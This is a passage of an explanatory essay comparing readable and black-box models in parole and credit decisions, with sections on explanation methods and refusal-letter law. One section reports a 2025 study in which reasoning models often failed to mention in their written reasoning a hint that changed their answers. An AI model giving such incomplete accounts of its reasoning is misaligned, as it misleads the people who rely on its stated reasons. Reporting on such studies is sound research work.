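1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
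3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that the rule list's error rates are similar to those of COMPAS. Anyone who reads the list can see that it classifies a 19-year-old man arrested for the first time as a future offender, but not a woman of the same age with the same record. Many people would object to that, and they wouldn't need a statistician to do so.

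### What readability costs in predicting crime

*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* compares readable models with standard machine-learning methods on about 2,000 defendants from Broward County and 250,000 from Kentucky. The researchers predicted six kinds of new charge, such as violent or drug charges, within six months and within two years. In Kentucky, the AUCs of the best readable model and the best black box differed by 0.007 to 0.009 over two years and by 0.004 to 0.015 over six months. In the much smaller Broward County sample, the differences ranged from 0.002 to 0.026.

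These differences are small. Suppose 300 of 1,000 defendants would reoffend, and a court flags the 300 with the highest scores. If the scores follow bell curves, raising the AUC from 0.730 to 0.739 would help the court identify about three more of the reoffenders.

The shortest models did somewhat worse than the best readable ones. One of the better models for Kentucky adds up 28 numbers based on 14 facts, which a defendant could check with a calculator but would struggle to remember. The shortest Broward table has only three lines, giving one point each for being 31 or younger, having at least four earlier misdemeanor charges, and having been charged within the past three years. The total converts to a probability as follows:

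| Points | Chance of a new charge within two years |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 12% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 73% |

The 30-year-old man arrested for shoplifting would get one point for his age and another for his pending charge, assuming it is recent, so his risk would be 50 percent. The Kentucky table counts only earlier arrests. If he had two, he would get one point, which means a risk of 27 percent. The tables differ partly because the Kentucky data count only charges that led to a conviction.

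Moving a model to another place hurt its predictions more than making it readable did. When researchers trained standard machine-learning models in Kentucky and tested them in Broward County, the AUC for predicting any new charge fell by 3.5 to 6 points. When they trained the models in Broward and tested them in Kentucky, it fell by 5.1 to 8.6 points, and by up to 12 for the readable models. A court with a readable model from another state would therefore probably gain more by refitting it to local records than by buying a black box.

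These defendants were awaiting trial, not seeking parole, so Reed's state should run the same comparison on its own prisoners before concluding that it can replace the random forest. But it has little reason to assume that it needs a forest.

### What readability costs in credit

Rudin reports that black boxes also did no better than readable models on credit data from a competition Fair Isaac ran in 2018. Entrants had to build a black box to predict default and then explain it. Rudin's team entered a readable model instead and won a prize.

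Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, found something similar with loans from the website Lending Club. On loans issued after those used for training, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.665 and XGBoost, a black box that adds up many decision trees, had 0.669. An Explainable Boosting Machine did best, with 0.674. This kind of model draws a separate curve for each fact and adds up their heights, so a reader can see how the risk changes with income or loan size. Ten facts were enough to do about as well as all 87. However, the researchers made little effort to improve the black box.

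Other comparisons favour black boxes. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods in which ensembles, which combine many models, gained 3 to 5 points of AUC. *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025) found that ensembles consistently beat logistic regression and single decision trees. A neural network beat logistic regression by nearly 6 points on the Southern European lender's data that Alcarva studied.

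*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 sets of loan-default data. The best were neural networks already trained on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial. A lender gives such a network its past cases along with the new applicants, and the network makes predictions without further training. In a test on six of the datasets with the default rate set at 15 percent, one such network, TabPFN-3, had an average AUC of 0.783, compared with 0.716 for logistic regression.

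That gap would matter to a bank. Suppose 150 of 1,000 applicants would default and the bank lends to the 700 with the best scores. If the scores follow bell curves, about 66 borrowers would default under logistic regression and about 52 under TabPFN-3. With TabPFN-3, the bank would lend to 14 fewer defaulters and to 14 good applicants it would otherwise have refused. If it earns 100 on a repaid loan and loses 900 on a default, it would be 14,000 better off.

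But logistic regression is not the best readable model, so these comparisons probably overstate how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable one. A model like the Explainable Boosting Machine would make a fairer comparison, and Baesens and colleagues note that several studies have built readable models that lose little accuracy. TabPFN-3 also underestimated the default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, an error that the AUC doesn't measure. Logistic regression was almost exactly right on average. A bank using TabPFN-3 with a risk threshold of 10 percent might unknowingly accept people whose real risk was 11 or 12 percent, though it could correct this by recalibrating the scores.

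The strongest case for black boxes comes from lenders whose records are too detailed for any points table. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model at the digital bank Nubank that uses the amount, date and description of each customer's transactions. It improved AUC by 1.25 percent over a boosted-tree model that used 291 prepared facts. That would raise an AUC of 0.750 to about 0.759. The paper says this is about three times the gain from a typical successful update, and the bank now uses the model for credit decisions on more than 100 million people. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar system built by the bank Revolut also improves credit scoring, but gives only relative gains.

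Detailed records could particularly help people with thin credit files, but *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) points out that the models most likely to recognise these borrowers' strengths are often the hardest to explain. A recent immigrant might rather be approved without an explanation than refused with a clear one.

A lender can also make a black box more predictable, though not fully readable, by adding monotonicity constraints. These force the prediction to move in a sensible direction, so that another missed payment never lowers someone's estimated risk. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured the resulting loss in AUC on five datasets. It was typically below 0.2 percent on large datasets and reached about 2.9 percent at worst, on smaller ones. Ellis still couldn't recompute a constrained score, but the bank could truthfully promise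 that paying down a card would never raise the estimated risk, other things being equal.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes from some high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. A milder proposal would make organisations that introduce a black box report how accurate readable models are on the same task. On the present evidence, courts would give up very little under the ban. The reporting rule seems better for lenders, because a bank has a serious argument for a black box that is 6 points more accurate than the best readable model, but not for one that is only 0.3 points more accurate.

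### How Shapley values divide up a prediction

Institutions that keep a black-box model often explain its predictions with Shapley values, which assign each input a share of the prediction. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a payout among players according to what each contributed.

Suppose a loan model predicts a 10 percent chance of default when it knows nothing about an applicant. With only the applicant's low income known, it predicts 16 percent. With only the applicant's arrears (overdue payments) known, it predicts 20 percent, and with both known it predicts 34 percent. The two facts together add 24 points, but how much each adds depends on which comes first. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

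| Order in which the model learns the facts | Added by income | Added by arrears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income, then arrears | 6 (from 10 to 16) | 18 (from 16 to 34) |
| Arrears, then income | 14 (from 20 to 34) | 10 (from 10 to 20) |
| Average | 10 | 14 |

So income gets 10 points of the 24-point rise and arrears get the other 14. Ten facts can be put in more than 3.6 million orders, so SHAP, the most popular software for this, uses shortcuts and approximations.

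Most models can't run with a fact missing. The software therefore fills the gap with values from a comparison group of other people and averages the results. Suppose that half of this group has a low income and a tenth is in arrears, with no connection between the two. The model's actual predictions could then be:

| | In arrears | Not in arrears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low income | 34% | 14% |
| Higher income | 6% | 3.8% |

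For a person with a low income whose arrears are unknown, the software computes 0.1 × 34 + 0.9 × 14, which is the 16 percent used above.

An applicant could easily misread "Arrears: 14 points" to mean that clearing the arrears would cut the risk from 34 to 20 percent. According to the model, it would cut the risk to 14 percent, while a higher income would cut it to 6 percent, although income got only 10 points. If the bank's threshold is 10 percent, the higher income would get this applicant the loan and clearing the arrears would not. The Shapley values are correct, but they don't show which change would get the applicant the loan, which is what most refused applicants would want to know.

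### Fitting a simple model around one person

A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates the black box only for people similar to the applicant. The best-known program for making one, LIME, works like this:

1. Make many copies of the applicant's record, each with slightly different facts.
2. Run the copies through the black box and record its predictions.
3. Fit a weighted sum of the facts to those predictions.
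4. Report the weights as the explanation.

Take Ellis, who uses 70 percent of a $10,000 credit card limit and has a predicted risk of 13 percent. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose LIME changes only the card balance and makes five copies:

| Share of card limit in use | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black box's prediction | 9% | 9% | 13% | 17% | 17% |
| Best-fitting straight line | 8.2% | 10.6% | 13% | 15.4% | 17.8% |

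The line rises by 2.4 points for every 10 points of the limit in use. Its slope has the right direction and roughly the right size, but the line would mislead Ellis. At 60 percent use, it puts the risk at 10.6 percent, just above the bank's threshold, while the black box would predict 9 percent and approve the loan.

The result also depends on how much the copies differ from the original. If LIME used only the three copies between 60 and 80 percent, the line would rise by 4 points instead of 2.4. Ellis would not know that someone had chosen the range.

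### Finding a change that flips the decision

A counterfactual explanation states what change in the facts would have changed the decision. A program finds one by altering the applicant's facts, running each altered version through the model, and keeping the smallest change that turns a refusal into an approval. The program doesn't need access to the model's inner workings, so the method is easy to apply and a company can keep its formula secret.

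Suppose the program finds three changes that would bring Ellis below the threshold:

| Change | New predicted risk | Size in dollars | Size in proportion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reduce card balances from $7,000 to $6,000 | 9% | $1,000 | 14% |
| Raise salary from $41,000 to $46,000 | 9.5% | $5,000 | 12% |
| Borrow $9,000 instead of $12,000 | 9.8% | $3,000 | 25% |

The change to the card balances is the smallest in dollars, while the change in salary is the smallest in proportion. Neither measure reflects how hard each change would be, and Ellis might find it easiest to buy a cheaper car. Some programs offer several options instead of choosing one. DiCE, for example, searches for changes that are small but also different from each other.

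Counterfactuals are better than Shapley values for answering Ellis's practical question, at least if the bank keeps the same model until Ellis applies again. They are much less useful to Reed if the smallest change that would flip his score is to his age at first arrest, which he can't alter.

### Choosing the explanation that looks best

In the example with low income and arrears, Shapley values give more weight to arrears, while a counterfactual points to income. Both explanations are accurate, so a bank could choose whichever suits it. Schwartz and colleagues note a similar problem within SHAP. When two facts are closely related, such as salary and savings, SHAP may split the credit between them or give one a positive value and the other a negative one, which makes its ranking of the most important facts hard to trust.

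The comparison group gives a bank even more room to choose. If it explains the 34 percent prediction by comparing the applicant only with other people in arrears, the starting point becomes 20 percent. Everyone in the group is in arrears, so the explanation attributes all 14 points of the rise to income and none to arrears. In the same way, a bank could make a model that penalises women appear to ignore sex by comparing women only with other women. The arithmetic would be correct, and an applicant who saw only the result could not detect the penalty.

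Banks can choose which counterfactuals to disclose, too. Bauer and colleagues warn that a lender might tell refused applicants to earn more or build a longer credit history, without disclosing a counterfactual showing that the model would have approved the same person with a different protected trait. They give reasons to expect this, such as the lender's interest in its reputation, but don't measure how often it happens. The omission could also be accidental, if an analyst accepts the software's default settings without thinking about the comparison group.

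An auditor can catch much of this by testing the model directly, for instance by changing only the applicant's sex and comparing the predictions. So giving auditors access to the model is safer than relying on the explanations a bank selects.

### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

Even if the bank picks its explanation method honestly, Ellis may still want to know whether the refusal was a mistake. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) proves that three popular methods, counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors, can't establish this, even when people combine them with sound common sense. Anchors looks for a condition that nearly always settles the decision for people like the applicant.

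If a counterfactual shows that the bank would have approved Ellis with a salary $50 higher, Ellis might reasonably think that the model has made a mistake, because two such similar people should get the same answer. But the mistake could be approving the person with the higher salary. Nearly every model makes some mistakes, and the explanation shows at most that this one makes a mistake about Ellis or someone similar.

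If LIME shows that asking for a larger loan lowers the predicted risk, that may mean only that some of the model's estimates are off, perhaps by too little to change anyone's decision. Common sense can also be wrong, since any threshold separates people who are almost identical, and a lender may have a good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old.

Freiesleben and colleagues suggest three kinds of evidence that, by the bank's own standards, could overturn a decision. The simplest is a false entry in the file that, once corrected, reverses the result. To find one, Ellis needs to see the recorded facts and try other values in the model. A counterfactual is a poor substitute because, even if the file contains someone else's unpaid bill, the program may advise Ellis to pay down a card, which would reverse the result but leave the error in place. *Counterfactual Explanations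 and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) similarly concludes that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation.

Relevant evidence that the model never considered, such as Reed's stroke, can also overturn a decision.

Their third kind of evidence is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the bank builds its model 100 times, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random starting numbers, and 30 of the models would approve Ellis while 70 would refuse. Whichever decision is right given Ellis's recorded facts, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong. The researchers want lenders to tell applicants how divided the models are.

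A split of 30 to 70 seems a good reason for someone to look at the application again, but not for automatic approval, because most of the models still produce a refusal. The split also complicates Rudin's argument. When many models are equally accurate, one of them is likely to be readable, but another might have led to Reed's release. A readable model would let Reed see the rule and check the sum, but it wouldn't show that the rule was the right one to use.

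### Reasons written by a language model

When a language model explains its own recommendation, the explanation is more text from the same model and may leave out whatever changed the answer. Even a fluent explanation therefore doesn't make Shapley values unnecessary.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Both models are now old, and exam questions differ from loan applications,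 so these percentages may not apply to a system a bank would buy today.

The same method would work for loans. A bank that checks a language model for bias by changing only the applicants' names could also read the model's written reasons. If 60 recommendations change and none of the reasons mention the name, all 60 pairs of explanations left out something that mattered. In the mortgage experiments by Bowen, Price and colleagues, stating that an applicant was black led to more refusals, and a written reason such as "insufficient credit score" could easily have hidden that effect. Until a bank has run this test, it should treat a model's stated reason as a checkable claim about the applicant, not as a record of how the model decided.

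### An independent body that writes the explanations

Bauer, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Institutionalizing explainability in credit scoring*, argue that better software won't stop lenders from choosing flattering explanations, because the available methods allow several plausible explanations of the same decision. They propose an intermediary between lenders and the public that would turn a model's behaviour into standard disclosures, and their 2025 paper describes how such an intermediary could work.

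Lenders would give the intermediary their models, the necessary training data and the documentation in confidence, so their formulas would stay secret. A refused applicant could then ask for a plain-language report that combines Shapley values with counterfactuals. For example, the applicant might learn that low income and past missed payments led to the refusal and that another $1,000 in savings would probably have changed it. Supervisors would get a separate report on the whole model, covering which facts influence it most and how well it performs for each demographic group. The process would be mostly automated, with experts checking difficult cases.

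Using an intermediary would deal with the problem of selection fairly well. If the intermediary used one comparison group for all lenders, no bank could hide the effect of sex by comparing women only with women. It would also help small lenders, which often buy their scores from another company and can't explain them.

The intermediary would not make the explanations more faithful, because it would use the same methods as the banks. Bauer and colleagues accept in the earlier paper that its reports would be second-hand accounts and should be labelled as such. But because the intermediary would hold both the model and the training data, it could also refit the model 100 times and tell Ellis how many versions would have approved the loan, or let Ellis correct a false entry and see the new result. That would give Ellis the kind of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues think can overturn a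 decision.

Deciding who would run the intermediary is harder. A public agency would be independent but might be slow and short of experts. A private company could charge lenders for certified reports, but it would then depend on the lenders it was supposed to check. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when the firms whose securities they rated also paid them. Bauer and colleagues suggest regulation, audit standards and requiring lenders to change intermediaries regularly. The intermediary would also hold personal data from many lenders, so one security breach could expose a very large number of people.

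Most of this machinery looks unnecessary for parole. A state has no competitors to hide its formula from, and it can refuse to buy a tool if the vendor won't let it publish the formula. If a points table predicts about as well as the random forest, the state can print the table in Reed's report so Reed can add up the points.

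## Giving a refused borrower the reasons

A lender that can explain its model does not always have to explain a refusal. When the bank's software rejects Ellis's application for a car loan, what the bank has to tell Ellis depends largely on where Ellis lives. An American bank has to give its main reasons, and a bank in the European Union has to explain how it assessed Ellis. A British bank can usually refuse without giving any reason.

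Suppose the facts are the same everywhere. As before, the model estimates Ellis's chance of default at 13 percent, above the bank's threshold of 10 percent. If Ellis had owed 6,000 on cards instead of 7,000, the estimate would have been 9 percent.

### Reasons in American law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B entitle Ellis to the specific principal reasons for the refusal, whether a person or a model made the decision. The bank can't just say that Ellis failed to meet its internal standards or scored too low. If it used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the company that supplied the report, disclose the credit score it used, and explain how to get a free copy and dispute mistakes. Leaving out some standard wording, the letter might read:

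> We cannot approve your application for a $12,000 car loan. Our main reasons are that your card balances are too high in proportion to your credit limits and your income is too low for the amount requested. We used a credit report from Bureau X, which did not make this decision. Your credit score was 648. You can get a free copy of the report within 60 days and dispute any errors in it.

Ellis now knows that the card balances are a problem, but not how far they have to fall or whether lowering them would be enough, and Regulation B doesn't require the bank to say.

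Its official commentary also lets lenders pick the reasons in more than one way. A lender that uses a points table can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. It then reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. Suppose the pass mark is 150 and Ellis gets 135:

| Factor | Ellis | Average, people who just passed | Average, all applicants |
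| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Card balances | 20 | 35 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 35 | 40 | 52 |
| Recent applications for credit | 38 | 36 | 37 |
| Income | 42 | 40 | 44 |
| Total | 135 | 151 | 163 |

Compared with people who just passed, Ellis lost the most points on card balances (15). Compared with all applicants, Ellis lost the most on length of credit history (17), followed by card balances (10). A refusal letter could accurately start with either reason. But starting with card balances would show Ellis a change that could supply the missing 15 points, while starting with credit history would suggest that Ellis can only wait.

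A bank that uses a machine-learning model may have no points to compare. It can use Shapley values instead, but its choice of comparison group affects the reasons in much the same way.

### The withdrawn guidance on complex models

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a circular, a public statement of how it reads the law, saying that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons. Under this reading, a lender could not excuse itself by saying that its model is too complex to explain.

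Regulation B includes a sample form that lists common reasons for lenders to tick. According to a 2023 circular, a lender has to write its own reason if none of those listed describes the real one. For example, a lender that lowers someone's credit limit because of where they shop would probably have to say more than "purchasing history".

The bureau has withdrawn both circulars. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* dates the withdrawal of the first to May 12, 2025, and PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists the second among the documents affected. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau argued that it was reducing enforcement that overlapped with other regulators' work, and that non-binding guidance creates no substantive rights.

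Lenders must still give reasons, because the statute and Regulation B require it. Even the American Financial Services Association, a lenders' lobby, says in a letter to Colorado officials, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026), that federal law requires accurate and specific reasons, including when lenders use complex algorithms. NCLC (2025) explains that borrowers' lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court. But a lender with an unexplainable model probably has less to fear from the bureau than it did in 2023.

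### What Colorado adds

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed the new law on May 14, and that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) described preparations for the new law, which was still due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

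Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a lender has 30 days to tell a refused applicant, in plain language, what part an automated system played. It must also explain how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of data it used. The applicant can ask to correct false facts and, where this is "commercially reasonable", to have a person reconsider the decision. A lender can put all this in the federal notice, so Ellis's letter would gain a paragraph like this one:

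> An automated system scored your application, and that score determined the result. At this link, you can see the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of data it used. You can also request your data there, correct mistakes in it, or ask for a person to reconsider our decision.

The state's first draft of the detailed rules, in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would have required much more. A lender would have had to disclose the person's score, any inference that contributed to the refusal, and any fact that led to automatic denial, such as a credit score of 580. But the draft excused lenders from these requirements when they send a federal notice, as they do after refusing a personal loan, so Ellis would have had to ask for the score separately. The fullest letters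 would have gone to people who get no federal notice, such as a cardholder whose debt a bank sends to collectors because a model predicts they won't pay.

PYMNTS reports in *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) that the department revised the draft in October and has now adopted final rules, which cover loan servicing and debt collection. Banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan, according to Crosman's summary in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026).

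Ellis could use the law to correct a false debt but not to dispute the 13 percent, because the right to correction doesn't cover predictions and scores. Ellis also couldn't sue the bank under this law, which only the attorney general can enforce.

### SCHUFA and the score that counts as a decision

In the European Union, the right to an explanation grew out of data-protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, argued that the article didn't apply to its scores, because it only supplied them and its customers made the decisions.

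If that argument had succeeded, a refused borrower might have had nobody to ask for the reasons. The bank couldn't have explained a score it hadn't calculated, and the bureau could have replied that it hadn't refused the loan.

The EU's Court of Justice rejected the argument in December 2023. It held that a bureau's score falls under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract (Górski 2026, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*). According to *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, the judgment confirms that such decisions are forbidden in principle, with some exceptions and safeguards. The paper also concludes that a decision still falls under the article if a human reviewer rubber-stamps the output.

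The test leaves some room for argument. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants below a certain score clearly draws strongly on the score. If it refuses only 60, someone has to find out how it chose them, and applicants can't see that from outside.

### Dun & Bradstreet and a €10 phone contract

The next important case began when an Austrian woman tried to extend a mobile phone contract. Langenbucher and Bauer recount in *Explaining Credit Scores* that the company refused because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too weak for a payment of €10 a month. When she asked the bureau about her score, it sent her one that showed excellent credit. Even a complete explanation of that score would not have told her why the company refused her.

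She went to the data-protection authority and then to court, and the bureau said the details were trade secrets. An expert the Austrian court appointed thought the bureau should disclose her personal data, the value it had assigned her on each factor, the ranges of raw data that would produce the same value, and the formula that turned these values into a score. The expert also wanted a list of other people the bureau had scored by the same rules.

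In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to learn the procedures and principles by which the bureau had used her data to reach a specific result. The explanation has to be easy to understand, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The court suggested telling her how far different data would have changed her score. It also held that a company can't refuse all explanation by calling the information a trade secret. The bureau can give the disputed material to a court, which decides what she may see.

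Langenbucher and Bauer object that a formula too complicated for the borrower may be clear to the borrower's expert. Without the formula, that expert can't check whether the company has picked the explanation that makes the company look best. The objection seems right, but it supports giving experts access to the formula rather than putting it in a letter. Ellis would learn more from one sentence about card debts than from the expert's whole list.

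### The new Consumer Credit Directive

Since November 20, 2026, European borrowers have had a more direct right to an explanation. Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. A borrower no longer has to show that the lender drew strongly on a score, so a bank can't avoid the duty to explain by having a clerk look at each file.

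The bank must give a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. A good letter to Ellis might say:

> A computer model used your income, debts and payment record to estimate the chance that you would not repay. We refuse loans when that chance is above 10 percent, and yours was 13 percent. Your card debts of €7,000 raised the estimate most. If they had been €6,000 and everything else had been the same, the estimate would have been 9 percent, and we would have approved the loan. You can ask a member of our staff to review the decision, and you can tell us anything you think we have missed.

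A bank might try to explain less to a refused borrower, because it is still unclear, as Górski observes, what the "logic" of a system includes. It could mean anything from a statement that the bank used AI to a set of equations.

Some courts have read the similar wording in the GDPR narrowly. An appeal court in Amsterdam and an administrative court in Austria required disclosure of only the weights that a model gives each factor across all its cases. Those weights could mislead Ellis, because a model might give income half the weight in general but refuse Ellis mainly because of card debts. In the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, the court wanted an explanation of how the bureau had used the woman's own data, which makes a letter that lists only general weights harder to defend.

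Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that harm them, including the role a high-risk AI system played and the main elements of the decision. The act treats credit scoring as high-risk, but Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right. Górski concludes that the directive applies instead for consumer credit. The start date of Article 86, originally August 2026, therefore matters little to Ellis.

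### Britain's missing right to reasons

British borrowers generally have no right to the reasons for a refusal, according to Sargeant, in *Mind the Gap*. The UK version of Article 22 used to offer some protection when a computer alone made the decision. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 repealed it and lets companies automate most decisions by default, provided they tell people about significant ones and let them comment, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. A bank could comply with a letter like this:

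> We cannot offer you a loan. A computer made this decision. You can send us comments, contest the decision, or ask a member of staff to look at your application.

Ellis can write back, but has no idea what to write about.

Sargeant criticises the act because its safeguards apply only when there is "no meaningful human involvement", a phrase it does not define. A bank could pay someone to click "confirm" on each refusal, then argue that a human had been involved. The act also limits its strictest rules to decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, although a model can discriminate through postcodes.

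The third complaint is that the safeguards concern procedure, so people may get general information when they need to know about their own case. Sargeant proposes a right to reasons for every refusal of credit, as in American law, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Nobody would then have to argue about how involved the clerk was. The right would also help people whom a loan officer turned down on a hunch, who need reasons just as much.

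### Górski's charge of regulatory fiction

Górski argues that even a right to an explanation can become a "regulatory fiction", in which a lender formally complies but the borrower learns nothing useful. Engineers developed explanation software to find faults in models and improve them, so its output suits engineers. Borrowers need to understand a decision well enough to challenge it or act on it, and neither a list of weights nor a statement that the bank used AI helps them do that.

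Górski therefore wants the legal term "explanation" to include a justification, which would set out the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument that connects them to the decision. Just as a Polish judge who relies on an expert's opinion can't write only that an expert decided the case, a bank that refuses a loan should have to give more than the score as its reason.

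The evidence comes partly from research in which lawyers weren't sure what to make of passages that software had marked as important to its answer. Tax lawyers also found such explanations completely unlike the material they usually work with. This is good evidence against sending people raw software output, but those lawyers weren't borrowers reading about their own debts.

The European letter to Ellis shows that a technical explanation can be useful if someone puts it into plain words. Software found that a card debt of €6,000 would have reversed the decision, and Ellis can act on that immediately. However, the letter doesn't say why card debt should matter. To justify the refusal, the bank might add:

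> The law allows us to lend only to people who are likely to be able to repay. You take home €2,750 a month. Rent and living costs take €2,100 of that and card payments €210, which leaves €440. The loan would cost €279 a month, so you would have €161 left for anything unexpected.

Ellis now has something to argue with. Perhaps a flatmate is about to take over half the rent.

If the model never used rent, though, the bank has written a respectable argument for a decision it made on other grounds. Górski accepts that people also reach decisions in one way and justify them in another. But a judge who can't write a convincing justification may realise that the ruling is wrong and change it. The bank's letter would provide a similar check only if the bank approved the loan whenever the justification failed, for example after Ellis produced the flatmate's signed lease.

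Górski suggests that a language model could draft these justifications, supported by fixed rules because such models sometimes invent facts. Those rules could check the arithmetic in Ellis's budget, but they couldn't show whether the budget affected the refusal.

### What lenders say against fuller notices

The American Financial Services Association opposed much of Colorado's first draft. It said in a letter that publishing exact cut-offs would encourage people to game them, and that detailed disclosures would help fraudsters reverse-engineer models. The letter is a lobbying document and offers little evidence, but some of its objections are reasonable.

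Whether gaming harms a lender depends on what the applicant does. If Ellis pays off $1,000 of card debt from savings, the bank may well get a safer borrower. If Ellis borrows the $1,000 from a friend until the loan comes through, the model's risk estimate falls even though the risk hasn't changed. The bank could guard against this by looking at card balances over several months.

Reverse-engineering seems a smaller danger for ordinary credit models. The association itself says that a consumer is unlikely to reverse-engineer a model alone, and Langenbucher and Bauer argue that explanations of single scores typically don't reveal enough to reconstruct a whole system. The danger is greater in fraud detection, because a criminal who learns what triggers an alarm can avoid it. Colorado's law already exempts disclosures that would compromise legally required fraud prevention.

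Protecting trade secrets is a better reason to withhold a formula than to withhold Ellis's own data. Colorado lets lenders withhold trade secrets if they tell the applicant they have withheld something. The association also wanted to withhold specific inputs that could reveal how a model works, or to present them only in aggregate. But if the bank tells Ellis only that it considered "payment history", Ellis can't tell that the file contains someone else's missed payment.

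The letter cites one member's estimate of the cost of compliance for a narrow kind of employment decision, which the member makes 10 to 15 times a year. Compliance would take four to six months of work and cost more than $200,000, or at least $13,000 per decision in the first year. A lender that spent the same amount but refused 100,000 applicants a year would pay $2 for each. Fixed costs like these are a good reason to give small lenders a standard form, which the association also requests, but they do little to justify a large bank telling refused borrowers less.

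Lenders have a stronger complaint about time, since expecting them to build a new system within weeks of the final rules seems unreasonable. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least twelve months after the final rules and criticised the state for publishing no figures on compliance costs. The attorney general has said that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that this promise isn't binding.

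### Whether the letter helps

A notice can help Ellis correct a mistake only if Ellis reads it, orders the credit report, recognises the mistake and gets someone to fix it. The Federal Trade Commission tested the later steps in a study of 1,001 American consumers that it sent to Congress in 2012. Researchers helped the participants check their credit reports. About one in four found a mistake that might affect their score, and about four in five of those who filed disputes got some change made to a report. Of all participants, slightly more than one in ten saw their score change, and about one in twenty saw it change by more than 25 points.

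So disputes can work, and for some people the change could decide whether they get a loan. But the participants had expert help, and they weren't a sample of people whom a lender had just refused. We therefore can't conclude from the study how many people who receive a refusal letter get their record corrected without help.

A short reason can also hide the mistake that caused it. Suppose the credit bureau has recorded Ellis's $20,000 card limit as $10,000. The American letter says card balances are too high in proportion to limits. Ellis does owe $7,000, so the reason sounds plausible and Ellis may accept it. If the letter said "you owe $7,000 of a $10,000 limit", Ellis would notice the error.

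In the British experiment on imaginary credit applications, even the most helpful explanation made false facts harder to notice, so adding more text may not solve the problem. It may help to print the few recorded facts that mattered most on a separate page and ask the applicant to check each one. A lender would have to test this on real applicants.

Someone also has to decide who is right about a disputed fact. Under Colorado's first draft, the applicant's word was enough to prove a fact wrong if the lender had obtained it from someone else and had no documents to support it. The American Financial Services Association objected that lenders seldom hold the documents behind a credit report, so applicants could get rid of a real bankruptcy by denying it. It wanted lenders to be able to send applicants to the credit bureau, which has to investigate. Doing so protects the lender, but Ellis may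 lose the car while waiting for an answer. For something as simple as a card limit, the bank could ask to see a recent statement.

It is hard to find out whether refusal letters help people qualify later, because people who act on a letter are probably better organised than those who throw it away and might have got a loan anyway. A lender could avoid this problem by randomly sending refused applicants either the usual list of reasons or a letter with their own figures and a change that would have reversed the decision. Two years later, it could compare how many in each group had corrected a mistake, obtained a loan and kept up the payments. It would need to track repayment as well as approvals, because if the letters led people to hide debts for a week, both approvals and defaults would rise.

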